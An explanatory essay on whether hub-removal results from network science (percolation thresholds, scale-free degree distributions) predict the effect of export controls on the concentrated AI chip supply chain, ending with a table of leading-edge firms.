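# Does removing hubs from a scale-free network predict what happens when AI chip suppliers are restricted?

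## What is being compared with what?

A supply network consists of the firms that contribute to a product and the trading relations between them. A well-known result in network science is that one family of networks, called scale-free, stays connected when members drop out at random but breaks apart when its hubs, the few members with the most connections, are removed. The chips that train and run AI models also depend on a few firms. At some steps of their manufacture only one company, or only three, can do the most advanced work, and the United States uses export controls (rules that forbid or license sales of listed goods to listed buyers, uses or countries) to keep some of that work's products out of China. This suggests that restricting a handful of firms should do to China's supply of AI chips what removing the hubs does to a scale-free network, but the forecast depends on how closely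 the two systems resemble each other.

### A supply network as nodes and links

A supply network can be drawn with a dot for each firm and a line between any two firms that trade. The dots are called nodes, the lines are called links, and the number of links a node has is its degree. For example, twenty small workshops might make car parts for three manufacturers. Sixteen of the workshops sell to only one manufacturer and four sell to two, which makes 24 links. Manufacturer A buys from fourteen workshops, B from six and C from four; A shares two suppliers with B and another two with C. The average degree of the 23 firms is about two, while A's is fourteen. A node whose degree is far above the average, as A's is, is called a hub, whether or not another firm could replace it.

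If any one of the workshops closes, the other 22 firms stay connected, meaning that a path of links leads from each of them to every other. If A closes, ten workshops have no customer left, and the other 12 firms split into a group of seven around B and a group of five around C. Every workshop can still make parts, though, and B and C can still buy all the parts they bought before. Connection is therefore different from flow, which is the quantity of goods that gets through the network per unit of time.

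Twenty-three firms are too few to call scale-free, a term that describes how degrees (the number of links each node has) are distributed across a large network. In a scale-free network, the fraction of nodes with degree *k* falls off as a power law, in proportion to *k*^(−γ), where the exponent γ usually lies between 2 and 3. With γ = 2.5, doubling the degree divides the number of nodes by about 5.7, so for every hundred firms with ten links, about eighteen have twenty and three have forty. This decline is slow enough for very large hubs to exist. In a network of a million nodes with that exponent, the largest hub has on the order of 10,000 links. If links were placed at random and each node had only a few on average, the largest would have about a dozen. Researchers often use the looser term "heavy-tailed" for any network with a few very well-connected nodes, whether or not the exact power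 law fits.

*Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026) maps about 77,000 firms and 197,000 links in the car industry, using a commercial database. The database records no trading relation for some 44,000 of the firms. All but 74 of the rest belong to a single connected piece. Network scientists call such a piece the giant component when it contains a sizeable fraction of all nodes in a large network. The degrees are heavy-tailed, and the number of suppliers a firm has varies more extremely than the number of its customers. The database leans towards sales by large parts makers to car manufacturers, so the exact shape should be treated with some caution, but Rolf and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a different commercial dataset that found the same imbalance. In these networks, as in the example of the workshops,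 the biggest hubs tend to be firms that buy from very many others.

### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia, the American market leader, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, both design AI chips and leave the manufacturing to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers five large designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. It measures that capacity in H100-equivalents, which are the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The unit is based on a chip's rated speed and leaves out memory and software. In a separate analysis of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei will produce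 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of Nvidia's computing capacity for that year.

An AI chip leaves the factory as a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic dies do the computing. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them and supply data fast enough to keep them working. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon full of copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two logic dies and eight stacks of memory in this way.

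A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, prints the logic dies on silicon wafers. According to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, TSMC in Taiwan had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 6%, and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5%. These are shares of revenue from all kinds of chips, and they depend on how the industry is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a wider definition and expects TSMC's share to reach 44% for the year.

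For AI, it is more informative to count the firms that can work at the leading edge. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, have a manufacturing process of the newest generation, which the industry calls 2 nanometres. Samsung and Intel had products on the market first, in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). SMIC does not have such a process. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. TSMC also does much of the packaging, the step that puts logic and memory together on the interposer, and has raised its target for that work to 125,000 wafers a month. China is least behind in packaging, because foreign chip firms have for decades sent this work to Chinese companies such as JCET.

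Nearly all the memory also comes from three firms. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had about 50% and 33% of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron had about 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Their order can change quickly; a year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is not in the HBM ranking, although it had 10% of the market for DRAM, the memory used to build HBM stacks. CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, have begun to produce HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined output for 2026 is enough for roughly 240,000 of Huawei's chips. In the same analysis, Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers.

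Foundries and memory makers depend on the firms that build their machines. Lithography machines use light to project a circuit's pattern onto the wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns in one pass. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, though *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* (Lahiri, 2026) mentions emerging competitors in the United States and China. SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. ASML can raise its output only gradually, largely because it depends on specialist suppliers such as the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*.

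At the other end of the chain, where companies put the finished chips into data centres, the buyers are concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Some firms occupy more than one place in the chain. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* attributes most of that to chips Google designed itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, own very little hardware and rent it from the data-centre companies, so a map of chip owners differs from a map of chip users.

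### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the inference from the one system to the other needs five premises.

1. Supply networks are scale-free.
2. Removing a few hubs from a scale-free network sharply cuts the flow through it.
3. The AI chip supply chain is such a network.
4. Restricting a few firms removes its hubs.
5. The network does not repair itself in the time that matters.

Together, these premises imply that restricting a few firms will sharply cut the flow of AI chips, and that the cut will last. The argument depends more on premise 3 than on premise 1, which is only a reason to expect premise 3 before anyone has counted the links. Premise 2 goes slightly beyond the theorem behind it, which concerns whether nodes remain connected. As the workshop example showed, a network can lose its connections while most of its goods are still sold.

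No author appears to have put forward all five premises, so the argument has to be pieced together from largely separate literatures. Premises 1 and 2 are common in research on supply chains. For instance, *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network* (2026) reviews earlier work in which heavy-tailed links between firms make a network robust to random failures but highly vulnerable at its hubs. *Modeling Supply Chain Interaction and Disruption* (2024) comes close to premise 3, finding scale-free features in the supply network for car chips on the Chinese market. Car chips, however, are a different product from AI chips and have different makers. NSPDI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, simulated the removal of hubs from world trade in microelectronics. For many key materials,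 removing the best-connected 10% of trading countries broke up the entire network. But the nodes in that simulation are countries, and no export control removes 10% of trading countries from the market.

Premises 4 and 5 belong to political science. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, come closest to making the whole argument. They take the vocabulary of nodes, degree and hubs from network science, cite the original experiments on removing hubs, and argue that a state with legal authority over the hubs of a global network can cut its rivals off from it. Their version of premise 5 is that once a lopsided network has formed, newcomers connect to the nodes that everybody else already uses, so in the short to medium term the pattern reinforces itself and is hard to change. Their argument requires a very unequal distribution, but not necessarily a power law.

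Farrell and Newman's evidence comes from bank messaging and the internet. They mention supply chains only in passing, as another area where something similar may be happening, which limits how far their account applies to chip suppliers. Banks use SWIFT, the messaging service through which they arrange international transfers, largely because other banks use it, so its many links make it hard to replace. An EUV machine is hard to replace because almost nobody knows how to build one, and that would be just as true if ASML had only one customer. Farrell and Newman also doubt that their reasoning applies to goods with many suppliers and no need for a shared network.

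Work on chip policy has mostly developed separately from network science, using market shares and chokepoints instead of degree distributions. Its conditions for success also don't depend on how many links a firm has. Dallas (2024), writing for the Wilson Center, argues that American control over chip-design software and manufacturing equipment gives real leverage only if the supply chain is linear and China cannot achieve its strategic goals without the final product.

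If the five premises were true, governments would need to restrict only a few companies to slow a rival's progress in AI, and could pick them by counting links. The damage would be far out of proportion to the number of companies restricted. Thousands of smaller traders and parts makers would hardly be worth watching, because losing a small node barely affects a scale-free network. The rules would also need little upkeep, because the network would not heal.

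The word "hub" is awkward here, however, because the hubs of the car network are mainly buyers, while the firms whose sales the chip controls restrict are mostly suppliers. Almost the only possible buyers of ASML's EUV machines are the few companies that make leading-edge logic or memory, so a ranking by number of customers would put ASML below many screw manufacturers. Losing a buyer and losing a supplier also cause different kinds of harm. When manufacturer A closed, its suppliers lost their sales but the parts still existed; if the only maker of EUV machines stopped delivering, there would be no new machines to reroute. ASML is a chokepoint supplier, a firm whose output the final product needs and which buyers cannot replace soon enough, however few links it has. Trade figures do not readily show which firms or countries are chokepoints. In a companion study of exporters that may be hard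 to replace, NSPDI warns that measures based on existing trade can mistake habit and preference for real dependence.

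## Why does removing a few hubs break a scale-free network?

Premise 2 of the argument, that removing a few hubs sharply cuts the flow through a scale-free network, goes back to a paper about the Internet and the web. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) simulated deleting nodes from four networks, either at random or starting with the best-connected node, and measured what remained. Physicists soon derived the same behaviour from a formula that needs only how many links each node has.

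### The original experiments

Two of the four networks were artificial. Each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so they differed only in how the links were arranged. In the random graph, every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked, and most nodes ended up with close to the average of four links. The scale-free network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Under this rule, called preferential attachment, nodes that gain many links early tend to grow into large hubs. The other two networks came from real data. One was a map of the Internet's autonomous systems, the separately run subnetworks (such as those of phone companies or universities) that make up the Internet. The other was a sample of web pages and the hyperlinks between them.

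Albert and colleagues measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes, and the share of nodes in the largest connected piece. Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the random graph, the choice of nodes made little difference because all had about the same number of links. The contrast was largest in the Internet map, where removing 2.5% of nodes at random had no effect on the average path length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it.

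If the deletions continue, the largest piece eventually falls apart. The table gives the share of nodes that had to go before this happened.

| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Best-connected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 10,000 | 28% | 28% |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | no sharp break; shrinks slowly | 18% |
| Internet map | 6,209 | large piece persists at high rates of loss | 3% |
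| Web sample | 325,729 | large piece persists at high rates of loss | 6.7% |

Food webs behave similarly. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, they fragment after losing about 20% of their species if the best-connected are removed first, but only after losing about 95% if species are removed at random.

The table supports the usual summary that scale-free networks are robust to accidents and fragile to attack. But a targeted attack had to remove 1,800 of the artificial scale-free network's 10,000 nodes to break it, which is more than a few, and breaking the random graph took only about 50% more. The main difference between the two models is that the scale-free one withstands random loss better.

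### Where the threshold comes from

The formula comes from percolation theory, the mathematics of how large connected pieces of a network form and break up as nodes or links are added or removed. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) applied it to networks with any mixture of degrees.

Suppose someone picks a link at random and follows it to the node at its end. A node with twenty links is ten times as likely to be at that end as a node with two, because it has ten times as many link ends. The nodes reached in this way therefore have more links, on average, than nodes in general. Their average degree is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree:

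κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

where *k* is the degree of a node and the angle brackets stand for an average over all nodes. One of the κ links is the one just followed, which leaves κ − 1 ways onward. If κ − 1 is greater than one, each step opens up more nodes than the step before, and the network has a giant component. If it is less than one, the paths soon run out. A giant component therefore exists when κ is greater than 2.

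Now delete a fraction *p* of the nodes at random. Each onward link still leads somewhere with probability 1 − *p*, so the average number of usable ways onward falls to (κ − 1)(1 − *p*). The giant component vanishes when this number reaches one, which happens at

*p* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

Because κ depends on squared degrees, a few very large hubs can make it very large. In a scale-free network with an exponent γ between 2 and 3, κ keeps growing as the network grows. With a million nodes and γ = 2.5, κ is around 100, and random deletion has to remove about 99% of the nodes to break the network. When γ is above 3, κ levels off as the network grows, and random losses do break the network. In Cohen and colleagues' simulations with γ = 3.5, the giant component collapsed after about half of the nodes were removed.

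*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by the same group (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001), covers the case where the best-connected nodes are removed first. Deleting the hubs lowers κ in two ways. It takes the largest degrees out of the average, and it removes the links between the hubs and the remaining nodes. If the wiring is random, the surviving nodes lose links at random, so the formula for random loss applies again. The share of link ends that belonged to the deleted hubs replaces *p*, and the κ of the surviving nodes replaces the original κ. With γ = 2.5, deleting the top 1% of nodes removes about 22% of all link ends.

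### A worked example

Suppose a randomly wired network has ninety small nodes with two links each and ten hubs with twenty each. The theory is exact only for very large networks, so the node counts are best read as percentages.

The mean degree is (90 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 3.8, and the mean squared degree is (90 × 4 + 10 × 400) / 100 = 43.6. Dividing the second by the first gives κ ≈ 11.5, far above 2. Random removal must eliminate a fraction 1 − 1/10.5, or about 90%, of the nodes before the giant component vanishes.

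Removing only the ten hubs takes away 200 of the 380 link ends. Each link of a small node survives only if it leads to another small node, which has a 180/380, or 47%, chance. Every small node had degree 2, so κ among them was 2 before the removal, and a path arriving at one node had one other link to leave by. After the removal, it has an average of only 0.47 links to leave by, and κ is about 1.47. The giant component is gone, though only 10% of the nodes were removed. More than a quarter of the small nodes have no links left, half have one, and the average small node belongs to a chain of about three.

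Removing only some of the hubs does much less damage than removing all of them. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues (2000) solved the case in which only some of the nodes with a given degree are removed. By their equations, removing half of the hubs in the example leaves about 72% of the original nodes in the giant component. Removing 90% of the hubs leaves about 14%, and the giant component vanishes only when about 95% of the hubs are gone. *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks* reports a similar effect in a model of the Internet with 6,470 nodes, where an attack that missed only the biggest hub was far less effective.

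The hubs that must be removed are few only as a proportion of the network. For a scale-free network with an exponent of 2.7, Callaway and colleagues found that removing the most connected 1% of nodes destroys the giant component. In a network of a million firms, that would mean removing 10,000 firms, or every firm with more than about ten links. Most of them would not be considered giants. Callaway and colleagues use this point to settle a disagreement among earlier researchers about whether such networks are fragile or robust. The same network looks fragile when judged by the small share of nodes removed, and robust when judged by how few links the largest remaining hub must have before the network breaks.

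The threshold also depends heavily on how many links the least-connected nodes have. For γ = 3, the approximate equation in Cohen and colleagues' paper on attacks gives a threshold of about 2.5% if those nodes have one link and more than 21% if they have two. This probably explains much of the gap between the 18% for Albert and colleagues' artificial network, where every new node started with two links, and the much lower figures for the real maps.

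### Connectedness is not flow

Percolation became the standard tool for such questions because of one simplifying assumption. In their review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025) describe it as the assumption that any system must at least be connected as a whole to work. This is reasonable for a telephone network, where any user may want to call any other. It is less obvious for trade, where a firm needs its own suppliers and customers but may not need a path to every other firm.

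The worked example shows in numbers the difference between connection and flow that the car workshops illustrated. Of its 190 links, about 43 run between small nodes and survive the removal of the hubs. If every link carries the same quantity of goods, total trade falls by more than three quarters. If each link between small nodes carries ten times as much as each of the other links, total trade falls by only about a quarter. The giant component vanishes in both cases, because the formula doesn't include quantities. If every supplier instead halves its deliveries, the flow falls by half while every node stays connected. *Robustness analysis in an inter-cities mobility network*, a study of how to contain the coronavirus by isolating cities, measures the size of the giant component and the total remaining flow separately.

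The theory also treats all links as interchangeable. A small node that has kept one of its two links counts as connected, but if one link supplied glass and the other steel, and its product needs both, it has to stop production. In the example, this would stop half of the small nodes, in addition to the quarter that have lost both links. So the loss of the giant component can understate the damage to production as well as overstate it.

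In the calculation, nodes and links also have unlimited capacity, firms never replace lost partners, and any node that survives an attack works as before. In reality, a surviving firm may be unable to handle the business that used to go through a hub, or it may find a new supplier within a week.

Researchers also disagree on when to call a network broken. Artime and colleagues list studies that ended their simulated attacks when the largest piece had shrunk to 1%, 10%, 18% or 80% of its original size, depending on the application. They also point out that removing nodes in order of degree is only a shortcut for finding the set whose removal does the most damage. Finding that set would require testing about 10¹⁵ combinations in a network of only fifty nodes, and the set need not consist of the biggest hubs.

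The remaining assumption is that the nodes are wired together at random. Many different networks can share the same list of degrees. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compares three maps of the Internet with rewired versions and concludes that the degree distribution alone does not determine robustness. For example, whether links between well-connected nodes make a network more robust depends on how much spare capacity the nodes have.

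### The dispute over the Internet

The Internet was the most prominent example in the original work, and the one engineers objected to most strongly. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) examined how companies and universities connect their routers, the machines that forward data. A router can process only so much data per second, so it can serve either many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance cables are expensive, so operators combine traffic near its source and send it over a small number of fast lines. The core therefore consists of busy routers with few links each, while routers with many links sit at the edge, where they collect the slow connections of homes and offices. The backbone of Abilene, an American academic network that published its full layout, joined eleven cities in this way and had no hubs.

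Doyle and colleagues drew small networks with identical degrees that followed a power law. One had its hubs in the middle, as in the standard scale-free models. Another had a core like Abilene's and its hubs at the edge. With the same realistic limits on what each router could carry, the network with hubs at the edge carried more than a hundred times as much traffic, because the central hubs in the other network jammed. Doyle and colleagues then deleted routers one by one, each time choosing the one whose loss would do the most damage, and rerouted the remaining traffic. The network with central hubs was fragile, as the theory predicts. The network with hubs at the edge lost little traffic, because losing a hub cut off only the users attached to it. Even after substantial damage, it carried more traffic than the network with central hubs had carried when intact.

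This objection is strong against inferring fragility from a list of degrees, but weaker against the 3% figure in the table, because Albert and colleagues tested a map of autonomous systems, while Doyle and colleagues studied routers. The two levels look different. *DIMES*, a project that measured the Internet at several levels, found that the highest-degree nodes in the router map do not belong to its core. Holme, Karlin and Forrest's *Radial Structure of the Internet* found a clear division between a highly connected core and a sparse periphery at the level of autonomous systems, a structure much closer to the scale-free picture.

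*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* extends the criticism to autonomous systems, on different grounds. An autonomous system is an organisation with many machines in many places, so it is unclear what it would mean to physically attack and disable one. The Internet also has procedures for detecting a lost connection and rerouting data, which a map of links does not show. The paper accepts that economic or regulatory trouble could disable a whole provider. On balance, the critics have shown that the position of the hubs and the capacity of the nodes can reverse the result, but they have not shown that losing a hub is always harmless.

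### Vaccinating the hubs

The theory fits epidemics better. A vaccinated person can neither catch a disease nor pass it on, so vaccination removes a node from the network of contacts. Percolation also measures roughly what matters in an epidemic, because a single chain of contacts is enough to carry an infection across a population.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated a disease that people can catch repeatedly on two artificial networks with an average of six contacts per person. In the first, everybody had a similar number of contacts, and vaccinating about 38% of people stopped the disease whether they were chosen at random or by their number of contacts. The second network was scale-free. Random vaccination eradicated the disease there only if it reached almost everybody, but vaccinating the best-connected 16% was enough.

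The ratio κ also explains this. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximation, a disease persists if its spreading rate (the rate of infection along a link, divided by the rate of recovery) is greater than 1/κ. In the worked example with ten hubs, a spreading rate of 0.09 would be enough before the hubs were vaccinated, but the rate would have to exceed 0.68 afterward.

Real contacts are uneven, though less so than in a scale-free network. Manzo and van de Rijt (2020), in *Halting SARS-CoV-2 by Targeting High-Contact Individuals*, used a French survey in which 2,033 people kept diaries of everyone they spoke to at close range. The average was 9.5 contacts a day, and 36 people reported more than three times that many. People with many contacts did not have much shorter ones, so their extra contacts were real opportunities for infection. Above 19 contacts, the numbers fitted a power law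 with an exponent of 5.1, well outside the range that gives scale-free networks their special properties. Even so, when Manzo and van de Rijt simulated an epidemic with these contact numbers, targeting hubs contained it better than targeting people at random. This is evidence from a simulation, but it suggests that targeting hubs can work without an exact power law, as long as contacts are uneven enough.

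Targeting hubs requires knowing which nodes they are, and the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that this information is rarely available in practice. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003) proposed choosing people at random, asking each to name a random acquaintance, and vaccinating the acquaintance. Since following a link tends to lead to a well-connected node, this reaches many hubs without counting contacts. In scale-free networks, it stops an epidemic after vaccinating about 25% of the population, while vaccinating people chosen purely at random requires reaching nearly everybody.

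An infection copies itself, so a person with a thousand contacts can pass it to all of them without running out, whereas a factory with a thousand customers has to divide a limited output among them. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* simulates a disease that is closer to the factory's situation, because every infected node is equally infectious, however many links it has. Vaccinating the best-connected 0.1% of the population slowed the spread sharply in the standard model but only slightly in this one.

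## Is the AI chip supply chain a scale-free network?

Premise 1 is that supply networks are generally scale-free, and premise 3 is that the AI chip supply chain is too. Counting each firm's links could in principle settle both, but network scientists disagree about which distributions of links qualify as scale-free, and most records of trade between firms are incomplete.

### How rare are scale-free networks?

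For years, researchers plotted a network's degrees on logarithmic axes and called the network scale-free if the points fell roughly on a straight line. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied a stricter test to 928 datasets, including social networks, metabolic networks and maps of the Internet. For each list of degrees, they found the point above which a power law fitted best, discarded the nodes below it, and tested whether a power law could plausibly have produced the rest. They then fitted four other distributions to the same nodes.

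The most successful alternative to the power law was the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve. It also produces large hubs, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. It fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of the datasets. Only 4% of the datasets met the strictest standard, which required an exponent between 2 and 3, and 49% showed no evidence of a power law. About half of the maps of the Internet's autonomous systems, the kind of network that Albert and colleagues had attacked, met the second-strictest standard, compared with only 10% of all datasets.

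One objection concerns how Broido and Clauset combined several results into one verdict. A dataset can contain more than one list of degrees. In a supply network, for example, the number of suppliers and the number of customers are separate lists. To qualify for most of their categories, a dataset needed at least half of its lists to pass. Van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* that if exactly half of every network's lists passed, every network would be scale-free under this rule, but none would be if the rule required more than half. The objection is sound, but it makes only a moderate difference to the results. When Broido and Clauset required only one list to pass, the share of datasets in the strictest category rose to 18%.

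Other critics object to the demand for a pure power law. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) allows the nodes with few links to deviate from it, and concludes that scale-free networks are not rare. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) points out that the limited size of every real network distorts the pattern among the nodes with the most links. It compares networks with smaller samples of themselves and finds that many change with size as a scale-free network should.

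Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traces the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers use the term for a measurable property of a finite network, and others for the pattern a network would approach if it kept growing forever. Holme also endorses an older view that whether a distribution is heavy-tailed matters far more than whether a power law fits it.

For hub removal, it largely doesn't matter whether the degrees follow a power law, because the percolation threshold depends on the degrees themselves. A randomly wired network with log-normal degrees, for example, also withstands random removal much better than the removal of its hubs. If the median is two links and the mean is about six, then κ, the mean squared degree divided by the mean degree, is about 58 when degrees are treated as continuous. Random removal then has to eliminate about 98% of the nodes to break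 the network, while removing the best-connected 16% is enough.

The prediction that κ keeps growing as the network grows does depend on the power law. Broido and Clauset checked a closely related ratio and found no such general trend. Some networks with a few hundred nodes had higher ratios than networks several orders of magnitude larger. A fitted exponent is therefore a poor substitute for the actual list of degrees.

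### What records of trade between firms show

*Bow-tie structure and community identification of global supply chain network* (2020) directly supports premise 1. It covers 437,453 firms and 948,247 links from S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. The fitted exponents are 2.42 for incoming links (a firm's suppliers) and 2.11 for outgoing links (its customers), both in the range that defines a scale-free network.

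However, about 32% of the recorded links are loans rather than supplies, and another 9% are leases or licences. A bank that lends to thousands of companies is a hub in this network, although removing it would not take any parts off the market. The database also records only about two suppliers per firm. *Firm-level production networks* (Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of around forty, using tax records from Ecuador and Hungary. Those records should include nearly every sale between domestic firms, because Ecuador has no minimum value for reporting and Hungary's is now only about three dollars.

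The table compares the fitted exponents. Bacilieri and colleagues fit the share of firms with more than *k* links, which gives an exponent one lower than fitting the share with exactly *k* links, so the table adds one to their exponents.

| Source | Data | Exponent, suppliers | Exponent, customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacilieri and colleagues | Ecuador 2015, complete | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Bacilieri and colleagues | Hungary 2021, nearly complete | 3.7 | 2.4 |
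| Bacilieri and colleagues | Hungary 2015, large transactions only | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Bacilieri and colleagues | FactSet 2021, commercial, global | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| *Bow-tie structure* | S&P Capital IQ 2018, commercial, global | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Rolf and colleagues | Car industry, commercial, global | 1.9 | 2.9 |

In the complete records, the distribution of customers per firm has an exponent of about 2.5, within the scale-free range of 2 to 3, while the distribution of suppliers per firm has an exponent of about 3.5, outside it. A few firms sell to a large part of the economy, but no firm buys from a comparable share of it. In 2015, Hungarian firms had to report only transactions above roughly $10,000, and both exponents in that year's data fall within the scale-free range. So the missing small purchases made the supplier distribution look scale-free. Bacilieri and colleagues produced the same distortion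 by removing small transactions from the Ecuadorian data.

Commercial data can reverse the pattern. FactSet relies heavily on disclosures under American accounting rules, which require listed companies to name every customer that provides at least 10% of their revenue. A company can have at most ten such customers, but a large buyer can appear in the reports of hundreds of suppliers. FactSet adds links from other sources, so the limit is not absolute, but the rule probably helps to explain why its biggest hubs are buyers. The car industry may be a real exception, since a second automotive dataset, cited by Bacilieri and colleagues, has the same imbalance as the one Rolf and colleagues used.

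The hubs of a whole economy are mostly sellers. A seller with tens of thousands of customers is likely to provide something nearly every firm buys, such as electricity or telephone service. Specialised suppliers can be large without being hubs. Bacilieri and colleagues note that some firms with high sales have surprisingly few customers.

The percolation formula assumes random wiring, which the complete records also contradict. In both countries, two trading partners of the same firm trade with each other, on average, more than twice as often as they would in a randomly wired network with the same degrees. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. Supply networks are heavy-tailed, and in the two economies with the best data, the distribution of customers per firm is close to a power law, but that alone does not give a reliable threshold for breaking the networks apart.

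### Simulated attacks on the car industry

The closest thing to a firm-level map of a chip supply chain is in *Modeling Supply Chain Interaction and Disruption*, which covers car chips on the Chinese market. The network's largest connected component has 1,369 firms and 2,241 links. One of the data sources lists only each company's five largest suppliers and customers, and a language model helped fill in missing links. The paper calls the network scale-free because a plot of the degrees shows a few firms with far more links than the rest, but it reports no exponent or statistical test. Given Broido and Clauset's results, this is weak evidence for a power law, though it does suggest a heavy tail.

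The paper also simulates attacks on the firms with the most links, the firms closest to all others, and the firms with the most registered capital. Disruption then spreads from each failed firm to its partners. Attacks on the best-connected or most central firms often caused a sudden collapse, while the effects of attacks on those with the most capital spread more steadily. The network kept working, however, if firms' recovery rate was more than 0.4 times the strength of their partners' influence. The result therefore depends on an assumed recovery rate, which a map of links doesn't show.

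Rolf and colleagues simulated failures in their much larger map of the car industry and accounted for what each firm sells. In their model, a firm that loses a supplier asks up to three possible replacements a week. If it runs out of candidates or time, it may fail too. Only 6% of the links in the database specify a product, so the model picks the rest at random from each supplier's catalogue.

The experiments used three kinds of shock. In the first, one supplier failed. On average, about 16 more firms dropped out if that supplier was among the best-connected 10%, and about one or fewer if it had only one link. In the second, between one and 100 randomly chosen firms failed together. The third imitated the geography of the 2011 earthquake in Japan. All five major Japanese car manufacturers dropped out in at least 94% of those runs, although none was hit directly.

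The first experiment agrees with the idea that hubs matter most, but the second contradicts the scale-free prediction that random failures do little harm. A random failure can remove a hub indirectly, because links tend to lead to hubs. Only 9% of the randomly chosen firms were among the best-connected tenth of firms, compared with 94% of the firms that dropped out one step further down the chain.

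After 100 random failures, a median of 189 more firms dropped out, so about 0.4% of the firms in the simulation were gone. A year later, the network had lost a median of 54% of its supply capacity. The model exaggerates the lasting loss because failed firms never return. Still, the gap between the two percentages shows that the number of surviving nodes may be a poor measure of flow.

Rolf and colleagues compared several measures of a supplier's position with the damage its failure caused. Of the measures based on position alone, the number of customers did best, with a correlation of 0.49, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The number of suppliers, a measure by which the car manufacturers are hubs, had a correlation of only 0.13. An index that also included how many other firms offered similar products reached 0.83. It identified 32 of the 50 suppliers whose failures caused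 the most damage, compared with 18 for the number of customers. Part of this advantage arises because the index and the simulation judge similarity in the same way. The more robust finding is that the number of links misses most of the worst cases, even in a heavy-tailed network with tens of thousands of firms.

### What a map of countries leaves out

NSPDI's simulated removal of trading countries is a closer match for the AI chip supply chain. The export networks in that study were strongly centralised, with many materials passing through one main place of processing or manufacture, which helps explain why so many of the networks broke up.

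A link between two countries, however, can combine many firms and products. Suppose ASML stopped delivering EUV machines to Taiwan but continued to sell older models there. The link between the Netherlands and Taiwan would remain, so a simulation based only on links would show no change, though TSMC could no longer expand its most advanced production. Conversely, deleting South Korea removes every Korean exporter along with SK Hynix and Samsung, which is far more than any restriction on memory for AI chips would remove.

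Japanese research suggests how much such averaging can hide. Rolf and colleagues cite a simulation of failures spreading through a production network, in which about 11% of firms became inactive when each firm needed inputs from certain industries, and 23% when each needed specific products. Countries are broader categories than industries, so a map of trade between countries may miss even more. NSPDI's result supports the claim that trade in microelectronics is concentrated, but it can't show which firms the trade depends on.

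### Counting the firms at the leading edge

The most advanced part of the AI chip supply chain is small enough to count by hand.

| Step | Firms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 1 |
| Leading-edge logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | 3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 |
| Large designers of AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | 4 |
| Largest owners of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 5 |

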